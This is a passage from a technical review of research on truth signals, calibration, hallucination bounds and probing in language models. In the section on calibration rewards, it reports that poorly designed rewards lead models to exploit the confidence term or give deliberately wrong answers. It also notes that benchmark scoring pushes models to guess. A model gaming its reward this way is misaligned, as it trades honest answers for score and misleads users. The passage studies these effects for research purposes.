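The loss falls by 1 bit when $\rho = 0.5$, about 0.72 bits when $\rho = 0.8$ and about 0.08 bits when $\rho = 0.99$. Even the best model lost the same 0.72 bits in the Australia example, where nothing earlier in the text helped. Here earlier text does help, so a model can avoid that loss entirely. The reduction is smaller when the list of attributes is short, because a random draw sometimes lands on the correct one. For ten attributes and $\rho = 0.5$, the loss falls by 0.76 bits, from 2.42 to 1.66.

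At $\rho = 0.99$, most of the gain comes from the random texts, even though they make up only one text in a hundred. Knowing $T$ saves about 6.6 bits on each random text and about 0.014 bits on each truthful text.

No model receives $T$ as input. Truthful and random texts have the same format and vocabulary, so the only clue to $T$ is whether $y$ is the right attribute for $x$. To use that clue to predict the text better, a model has to compare the statement with what it has memorised. This is an advance on the persona hypothesis, because the model cannot infer $T$ from differences in style.

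### How a small network makes the comparison

The simplest network in the paper has a single attention layer followed by normalisation, a step that divides a hidden state by its own length. Each token has coordinates of its own, and attention takes a plain average over the tokens so far. Training adjusts only a matrix $W$, which determines what each token contributes to that average. After training, $W$ has a regular pattern:

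$$W e_x = -a_1 e_x + b_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = a_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - b_2 u_y .$$

The $e$ coordinates register which tokens have come in, the $u$ coordinates hold scores for which token comes next, and the four coefficients are positive. In words, a subject adds its remembered attribute and subtracts itself. An attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. A position that attends to both receives the sum:

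$$\zeta(x,y) = -a_1 e_x + a_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} + b_1 u_{g(x)} - b_2 u_y .$$

When France is followed by Paris, France adds a score for Paris, and Paris subtracts it. Paris also adds a score for France, which France subtracts. If the coefficients are equal, the scores cancel completely. When France is followed by Rome, France adds a score for Paris but Rome subtracts one for Rome, and Rome adds a score for Italy but France subtracts one for France. These four terms occupy different coordinates, so none of them cancel, and the squared length of $\zeta$ is larger than for the true pair by $2a_1a_2 + 2b_1b_2$.

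A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the state's components, so it can't measure the state's length. Before normalisation, no set of weights separates true pairs from false ones, because the state is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute. For any weights, the scores for France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same total as the scores for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so the two true pairs can't both score above a threshold that both false pairs score below.

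Normalisation removes the obstacle. It divides each state by its length, so a coordinate that was the same in every state becomes smaller in longer states. Suppose the four coefficients are all 1 and the position markers' contributions to the average cancel. The state at the attribute token is then the token's own vector plus a marker for its position, each of length 1, plus half of $\zeta$. For a true pair, the state has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the marker's coordinate becomes $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. For a false pair, the length is $\sqrt{3}$ and the coordinate becomes 0.58. A probe that used only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.65, would classify every statement correctly.

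The same division also changes the network's next prediction. After a true first pair, the second subject's correct attribute scores clearly above all the others. After a false pair, nothing cancels the attribute stored for the first subject, so it ties with the second subject's correct attribute, and the network spreads its probability more widely. The statement reading and the use reading are therefore both false, at least for this network.

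### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer network, including its attention pattern and token vectors. The corpus had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the texts were truthful. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the network had memorised the facts, but it still gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 in both truthful and random texts. Its internal representations of true and false statements abruptly became linearly separable after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million texts. At roughly the same time, the network began to give the correct attribute a lower probability in texts that had started with a false statement.

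This order makes sense because a network must store facts before it can compare a statement with them. The small reward for tracking truth may explain part of the delay. Increasing the share of truthful texts delayed the separation between true and false statements, though it still appeared when only one text in a thousand was random. As in the simpler network, probes found the separation only after the normalisation step.

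At the second subject, where the network needed the signal, the final AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 for hidden states of 64 numbers or more, but stayed at chance with 32. At the first attribute, where the false statement ends, the AUROC never exceeded 0.62, so a researcher who probed only there would have found little. In four of five runs, however, a deeper, three-layer network marked the statement at its end and then copied the mark forward.

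### From toy texts to trained models

The next experiment used English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. Ravfogel and colleagues made false versions by swapping in another answer of the same type, joined sentences into pairs that were both true or both false, and trained small transformers with a more standard design. The models again memorised the facts quickly and learned to separate true from false later, and by the end of training the final layer separated them almost perfectly. Because the researchers put the co-occurrence into the corpus themselves, the result shows that ordinary transformers respond to it when it is there, but not that web text contains enough of it. They also trained on one type of fact at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether languages and birthplaces would share a direction.

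They tested two consequences of the theory on Llama-3-8B, a model they had not trained. They had the model complete a sentence about a person's language after two true or two false sentences of the same kind. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after false sentences than after true ones. A linear classifier separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. They then took the average hidden state for true sentences at layer 11, subtracted the average for false ones, and added three times the difference to the model's hidden states during a run. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

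These findings fit the theory, but two other explanations also predict that false context will make a model more likely to answer falsely. One is the persona hypothesis, and the other is the simpler idea that models continue whatever pattern they have just processed. All three explanations require the model to somehow represent the earlier sentences as wrong, or at least unusual. The steering result would be more convincing with an unrelated direction as a control.

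A preliminary analysis of Pythia-6.9B is more relevant to the dispute about the objective, because Pythia-6.9B is a base model, trained only to predict text. Ravfogel and colleagues examined copies of the model that its developers had saved at many points in training. For each copy, they measured how often it completed a fact correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false context than after true context (as a difference in entropy), and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart.

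| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.217 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Next-token training on web text therefore produced a truth signal in Pythia, and the signal grew as the model learned more facts. Pythia did not show the toy network's long delay between memorising facts and separating true sentences from false ones, perhaps because a real model keeps encountering new facts throughout training. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* also reports no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy network's circuit may therefore be peculiar to small networks. The paper presents it as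 one mechanism that can produce a truth signal, probably among several, and does not claim that large models work the same way.

### Truth or the usual answer

In the toy corpus, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows its subject. This would hold even if most texts were unreliable, because random errors are spread across many attributes. With 512 attributes and only one truthful text in ten, the correct attribute would still follow its subject about 10% of the time, and each wrong one about 0.2% of the time. Many real errors, however, are shared. For example, nearly all people who think that humans use only part of their brains give the figure as 10%.

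If the false texts are consistent too, every one of them gives France the same wrong capital, and likewise for every other subject. A model that ignores $T$ then has a loss of exactly $H_2(\rho)$ on the last token, and a model that has $T$ has a loss of zero, so the reward for tracking $T$ is as large as before. But $H_2(\rho)$ equals $H_2(1-\rho)$, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not change the calculation. Prediction rewards the model for telling two groups of texts apart, and it would do so equally if the groups were written by fans of two fictional universes. The networks that Joshi and colleagues trained on sums were in a similar position, because the experimenters chose the "true" meaning of each operator at random.

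A researcher with some labelled sentences can still use the signal by finding out which camp is accurate and fitting a probe accordingly. The probe will work on a new topic if the people who were right about the old topics are also right about the new one. It should do badly on errors that otherwise reliable sources repeat.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests more directly whether training favours truth over organised error. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. He then measured how each model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the errors his generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters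 (the adjustable numbers) gave it 59%. In the usual test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, the model favoured the correct one 87% of the time. Krestnikov considers that figure inflated, because a model can favour the correct solution in such comparisons just by spreading its remaining probability over many different errors.

When the errors instead followed one consistent false rule, the advantage disappeared. Models from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 47% to 49% of equal-length pairs, and larger models of up to 3 billion did so in about 50%. When the consistent error outnumbered the correct solution by 60 to 40, the model favoured the error in 72% of pairs. Models did favour the truth over one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov can't say why. He measured output probabilities and did not probe hidden states,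 so his models might still have distinguished the two systems internally. His results suggest that the objective by itself gives truth only a modest advantage over disorganised error and usually none over a consistent falsehood.

The opposite extreme is a corpus with no falsehoods. Tracking truth would not improve prediction there, since $H_2(1) = 0$, and when Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of their network on such a corpus, no separation appeared. The network's attention settled on the current subject and ignored the earlier pair. In the simplified version, where attention had to average over everything, separation appeared even without false texts, as a by-product of how the network learned its facts. If this account is right, models need some falsehood in their training data to develop a truth signal, and a developer who filtered it all out would remove one reason for the signal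 to exist. This is hardly a practical concern with web text, and in the toy corpus one false text in a thousand was enough for separation to appear.

A more serious limitation concerns facts the model never learned. The toy circuit compares the observed answer with a remembered one, and the two cancel if they match. If the network has no attribute stored for a subject, nothing cancels, and a true statement about that subject leaves a long remainder, much as a false one does.

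## The case for a partial signal: calibration and facts without a pattern

The middle position in the dispute holds that training gives a model a usable difference between true and false sentences about facts that are frequent in its training text or follow a pattern, but not about facts that are rare and arbitrary. The best argument for it is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which proves a lower bound on how often certain models must be wrong. The result relies on calibration, which is also evidence that models carry some signal about their own correctness.

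### What calibration measures

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, apply the same test to language models. A model is calibrated if, among the statements to which it assigns a probability near $q$, about a fraction $q$ are true. Suppose three models give the same answers to 1,000 questions, get 600 right, and differ only in their confidence.

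| Answers | Right | Graded model's confidence | Overconfident model's confidence | Flat model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 (90%) | 90% | 99% | 60% |
| 300 | 180 (60%) | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| 300 | 60 (20%) | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| AUROC | | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.5 |

The graded model and the flat model are both perfectly calibrated, but the flat model's confidence is useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The overconfident model is badly calibrated, since it is right only 20% of the time when it is 80% sure, yet it ranks its answers exactly as well as the graded model does. So calibration alone doesn't refute the answer reading, and poor calibration doesn't support it. A calibrated model refutes it if its confidence also varies from one answer to the next. The model computes its probabilities from its final hidden state, so a difference in confidence is also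 an internal difference. (Whether its hidden states contain anything beyond those probabilities is a separate question.)

### Why prediction favours calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a base model should end up calibrated. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the favourite to 60%, and raising all the other answers in proportion, reduces the average loss by

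$$0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.3} - 0.6\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.6} \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}$$

per question. A model at a local optimum has no small adjustments left that would lower its loss, so it can't be overconfident in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They have to assume that base models actually get close to such a point, but the assumption is fairly modest. It requires only that training finds the improvements that are easy to learn.

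An answer counts as right here if it matches the text, so a model could be perfectly calibrated to a corpus that usually named Sydney as Australia's capital. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory doesn't predict calibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions.

The adjustment also requires the model's internal states to carry some information, before it writes anything, about how likely it is to end up at a particular answer. For example, a model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and to make all of these less likely it has to change its prediction for the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues predict calibration only where a model can estimate its own spread of answers from the question alone. They tested this on grade-school maths by training small add-ons to make that estimate, and the models whose add-ons did well were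 also better calibrated.

Their main evidence comes from more than 650 experiments on trivia and maths. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. Models were poorly calibrated on maths when they reasoned step by step first. On the grade-school problems, a base model's most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the samples gave it, so the model was underconfident. This fits the theory, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance.

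### Using a text generator as a classifier

Kalai and colleagues show that producing valid responses is, in a precise sense, at least as hard as recognising them. Their theorem uses the following quantities:

- $c$ is a prompt, $r$ is a response, and $\mu(c)$ is the probability that the prompt comes up.
- $p(r \mid c)$ is the probability of a response in the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and $\hat p(r \mid c)$ is the probability that the base model gives it.
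- $k$ is the largest number of valid responses that any prompt has, and $K$ is the smallest number of plausible but wrong ones. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model's response is wrong.

Now give the model a test. Half the items are prompts and responses from the training distribution, and half pair a prompt with a wrong response chosen uniformly at random. Label a response valid if $\hat p(r \mid c) > 1/K$ and wrong otherwise, and let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items that this rule mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

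$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{k}{K} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|,$$

where $A$ is the set of prompt–response pairs above the threshold. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between how often the model's own responses exceed the threshold and how often the training text does.

The proof has a separate case for each of the rule's two possible mistakes. Suppose the rule accepts a wrong response to prompt $c$. That response makes up at most $\mu(c)/(2K)$ of the test, but the model writes it with probability above $\mu(c)/K$, because the response passed the threshold. The model therefore writes accepted errors at least twice as often as the test contains them.

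The other mistake is to reject a valid response. Half the test comes from the training text, which is all valid, so doubling the rate of these rejections gives the share of the training text that falls below the threshold. The share of the model's own responses below the threshold differs from this by at most $\delta$. A prompt has at most $k$ valid responses, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/K$, so valid responses below the threshold make up at most $k/K$ of the model's responses. The rest of the responses below the threshold are wrong. Adding the results for the two kinds of mistake gives the theorem.

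Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ should be small after next-token training, for much the same reason as in the 70% example. If we multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor $s$ and rescale so that the total is 1 again, the slope of the loss (in natural logarithms) at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$, which has size $\delta$. If the slope isn't zero, a slightly different $s$ would lower the loss.

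The theorem doesn't make errors inevitable for every system. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never errs. It can do this because it is a poor model of its training text, with a large $\delta$.

### Birthdays

Suppose every prompt asks for the birthday of someone the training text never mentions, and the model gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance. The threshold is $1/364$, so each date's probability, $1/365$, falls just below it. The rule therefore rejects the right date along with the wrong ones and mislabels half the test. With $k = 2$ (the right date and "I don't know") and $\delta = 0$, the theorem gives an error rate of at least $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%. The actual rate is $364/365$, or 99.7%.

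How often such people come up can be estimated from the training text, using a method devised by Alan Turing. Remove one statement at random and check whether the rest of the text mentions its subject. The rest fails to mention the subject exactly when the subject appeared only once. A new statement stands in almost the same relation to the whole text, so the share of training statements whose subject appears once estimates the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. For facts with no pattern at all, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

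$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. With 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people who appear once, a perfectly calibrated model must err at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the guarantee falls below 8%. They also describe a calibrated learner that memorises every date it has seen and guesses the rest, and in the larger case its error rate is at most about 20%, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

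The bound counts errors about people who appear nowhere in the text. The number of people whose birthdays are mentioned once only indicates how many such people there are, and a model may well memorise the once-mentioned birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had already reached a similar bound in a setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers.

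Models also make errors that missing information doesn't explain. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A better model can get letter counting right because the task follows a simple pattern, but no improvement to the model can recover a birthday that its training text doesn't contain.

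### A model can lack the answer and still carry a sign of it

For birthdays that a model never saw in training, Kalai and colleagues' result supports part of the claim that nothing inside a model distinguishes true sentences from false ones. The model's training had no connection with the right date, so nothing computed from the model, including a probe's score on any hidden state, can pick out that date better than chance. "Her birthday is 4 March" and "Her birthday is 5 March" differ inside the model only in ways unrelated to which is true.

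The answer reading does much worse, even for these facts. A model that has memorised a birthday can give one date nearly all the probability. If it has never seen the person, a calibrated model gives each date about $1/365$, and that low probability correctly indicates that whichever date it writes is probably wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, as one would expect if its probability was spread widely. A detector that compared the three answers could have flagged them without knowing the right one.

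Such a sign marks ignorance, and it would look the same if the model guessed correctly. It would also be missing when a model has learned a popular misconception, because the model would then give the false answer with confidence.

### Objections to the assumptions

The theorem assumes that training text contains no errors, but real text does. Kalai and colleagues reply that these errors should only make a model err more, which is a reasonable defence of a lower bound. However, the middle position also requires that high-probability statements about common facts tend to be true, and that depends on the text being mostly right about those facts.

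Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, set out the assumptions of the 2023 version, which has no notion of truth beyond what a source of text might contain. If a model trained on Wikipedia writes a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia, the statement counts as a hallucination. The 2023 version also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This is close to right for birthdays but clearly wrong for many other subjects. For example, someone who has never read which language a Lisbon-born footballer speaks can still make a good guess. The general form of the 2025 theorem doesn't need this assumption, but the birthday bound does require facts without a pattern, so its percentages don't apply to facts in general.

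A model can also make these errors without being calibrated. Suppose a model puts all its confidence on one arbitrary date for each unseen person. Its $\delta$ is nearly 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, but the model is still wrong 364 times in 365. Das and Srivastava prove a general result along these lines. In the 2023 framework, the errors depend on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone doesn't remove the errors as long as the model keeps giving probability to such statements. A model that lacks a fact can avoid error by abstaining or looking it up, but not by becoming more confident.

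The main bound is useful only when there are many ways to be wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so $k/K$ is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

### Asking a model whether it is right

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were not well calibrated on question answering. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt included the lettered options, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

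For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, showed it that answer as a proposal, and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question also helped on short answers.

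They measured P(IK), for "I know", before the model had proposed any answer. They sampled 30 answers to each training question, recorded the share that were right, and trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict that share from the question. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the 52-billion-parameter model usually got right from the rest. In the last column, training covered every task except the grade-school maths.

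| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) carried over only partly to new tasks, where it was often poorly calibrated. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low scores to nearly all the story completions. Kadavath and colleagues also worried that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone. When they compared two similar models with different training data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

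More recently, Nakkiran and colleagues also found base models well calibrated, but on their measure larger models were no better calibrated than small ones. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, treats P(True) as a score that needs recalibrating on labelled questions before it can be read as a probability.

### How post-training changes calibration

Next-token training pushes a model towards calibration, but much of post-training does not. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found that Mistral-7B was fairly well calibrated both as a base model and after training on example responses with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but significantly miscalibrated after further training on preferences. The chat format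 may also contribute to miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

A post-trained model may keep the right order while its percentages become too extreme, like the overconfident model in the first table, so damaged calibration doesn't mean that post-training has erased the signal. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired a post-trained model's calibration on three tasks with a temperature of 2.5, which means dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. On a question with two options, this turns 99.3% into 88% and leaves the order of the confidences unchanged. Nakkiran and colleagues cite work by Plaut and colleagues in which chat models' probabilities were miscalibrated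 but still predicted correctness on multiple-choice questions.

Reinforcement learning that rewards a right answer with 1 and anything else with 0 gives the model no reason to report doubt. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that such training often worsens calibration and increases the rate of wrong answers. They have the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer, and they add a Brier score to the reward, which penalises the squared distance between $q$ and the outcome. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

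$$p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\right].$$

For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. That maximum is $p^2$, so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. In experiments, this reward improved calibration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

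If the Brier penalty counted double, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. Its expected score would be 0 for that answer and $0.3 - 2 \times 0.21 = -0.12$ for its best attempt. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards led models to exploit the confidence term, and that accuracy fell mostly on harder questions.

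A yes-or-no reward isn't always harmful. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave models a single pass-or-fail score after checking their output against retrieved documents. This reduced factual errors in long answers and led models to abstain on short questions when they were uncertain. What counts as a failure seems to matter more than whether the reward is binary.

### Why models guess

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. They argue that developers who optimise for such scores will produce models that guess, even if those models could recognise their own uncertainty.

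Their remedy is to state a threshold $t$ in the prompt, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong one. Answering then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). But as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out about an equivalent rule, the incentive doesn't ensure that a model knows its own chance of being right.

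Kalai and colleagues tried a version of this rule on four leading models in a 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. According to Moon, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than if they had never answered. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

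Moon's own experiments used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, and in the wrong direction. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was right. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. They mostly failed to apply the threshold even though they didn't have to estimate the probability themselves, so poor self-knowledge can't explain that result.

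An outside program can apply the threshold instead. Moon recalibrated P(True) on labelled questions and accepted an answer only when the recalibrated value exceeded $t$. At a threshold of 0.5, this method scored better than having the models abstain with the "I abstain" line. At 0.75, it scored worse than that line when Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another.

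## Whether true and false statements separate inside the model

Calibration concerns the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. The statement reading is the more basic claim that a model's hidden states don't differ systematically between true and false sentences that it reads. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 supplied most of the methods that researchers still use to test this claim. The models they tested are long out of date, so the studies' designs now matter more than their exact scores.

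### Testing on an unseen topic

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a dataset of 6,084 short sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. About half of the sentences are true. For the first five topics, they used tables of properties to write true sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, such as 34. ChatGPT generated the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

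"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" ran each sentence through OPT-6.7b or LLaMA2-7b, both with 32 layers, and saved the hidden state at the last token. It then trained a small neural network to label that state true or false. The network had three layers, so it could combine the numbers in more complicated ways than the weighted sum a linear probe uses. It was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts such as which companies are based in which countries.

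| Accuracy (%) | Cities | Inventions | Elements | Animals | Companies | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b, layer 16 | 92 | 89 | 69 | 78 | 87 | 83 | 83 |
| OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | 81 | 73 | 62 | 61 | 81 | 68 | 71 |
| BERT | 54 | 55 | 56 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 54 |
| Asking OPT-6.7b | 54 | 48 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 52 | 54 |

In the BERT row, the same kind of classifier used sentence representations from an older, smaller language model. In the last row, Azaria and Mitchell showed OPT three labelled sentences on the topic and asked it whether a fourth was true. Both methods did little better than guessing, so OPT's hidden states contained information that its answers did not reflect.

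The averages of 71% and 83% are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of five layers, which Azaria and Mitchell identified using the test sentences. The last layer averaged 64% for OPT and 71% for LLaMA2. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses this classifier, avoids the problem by choosing the layer using a separate set of sentences.

Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT write sentences that continued from a true statement. They thought a model might register errors it had already made. It writes one token at a time, and once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it has few truthful ways to finish, since Pluto is the second-largest dwarf planet. Three judges labelled 245 of these sentences. A classifier trained on the original dataset reached an AUROC of 0.76 on them at its best layer, but it called about 70% of the sentences true when only 49% were. Raising the threshold for calling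 a sentence true increased its accuracy from 64% to 71%.

The main criticism is that the classifier may have learned something that merely accompanies truth in this dataset. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for LLaMA 30b. Their versions did well on new topics, but most scored below chance on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested the method on altered versions of statements and concluded that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance. Later researchers have nevertheless kept testing on unseen topics, and many have reused the dataset's sentences.

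### Looking for truth without labels

Azaria and Mitchell needed statements labeled true or false, and people can label only what they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues had tried to avoid using labels a few months earlier, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

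It starts from a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and turns it into a contrast pair, one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". The experimenter runs both texts through the model. From each hidden state, the experimenter subtracts the average state for all texts with the same answer, so that the probe can't simply detect whether a text ends in "Yes". A linear probe then converts the two states into $p^+$, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and $p^-$, the probability that the "No" text is true. Nobody tells it which text is true. Fitting adjusts the probe's weights to reduce this loss, averaged over all the questions:

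$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Here are three probes that give different pairs of probabilities:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
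| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could score perfectly by giving 0.5 to everything if there were no confidence term, or by giving 0 to everything if there were no consistency term. To answer a question, the method averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which comes to 0.85 in the first row.

The loss doesn't determine whether a high average means "Yes" or "No". Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on each test set, so their evaluation used labels for that choice.

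"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested a method that works without labels on six models and ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, yes-or-no questions and similar tasks. The method was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five of the models. The average excludes T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. Taking the model's own preferred answer, after correcting for bias towards one label, gave 67.2%. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe with labels, gave 83.7%. All three scores were lower on GPT-J, the only one of the six with the left-to-right design of today's chatbots: 61.7% for the method, 56.0% for the model's own answers and 78.1% for logistic regression.

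In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions at the start had much the same effect, so the prompt may have lowered the model's accuracy just by being unusual, rather than by leading it to give wrong answers while it still represented the right ones internally.

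In many of these datasets, "truth" meant that a label fitted a passage, such as "positive" for a favorable review. This is broader than the truth of "The capital of Australia is Canberra", so success on reviews is only indirect evidence that models distinguish true factual statements from false ones.

### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself gives no reason to expect this. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a consistency term of $(h - h)^2 = 0$. One of its two probabilities is always 0, so its confidence term is also zero.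 The probe's total loss is therefore zero, the minimum, even though its answers show only which questions contain a q.

A linear probe may not be able to compute such a property from the hidden states, or fitting the probe may not find it. The theorem only rules out the argument that a low loss shows the probe has found truth. Whether a real probe finds truth depends on which features stand out in the hidden states, so Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to see what the probe would find.

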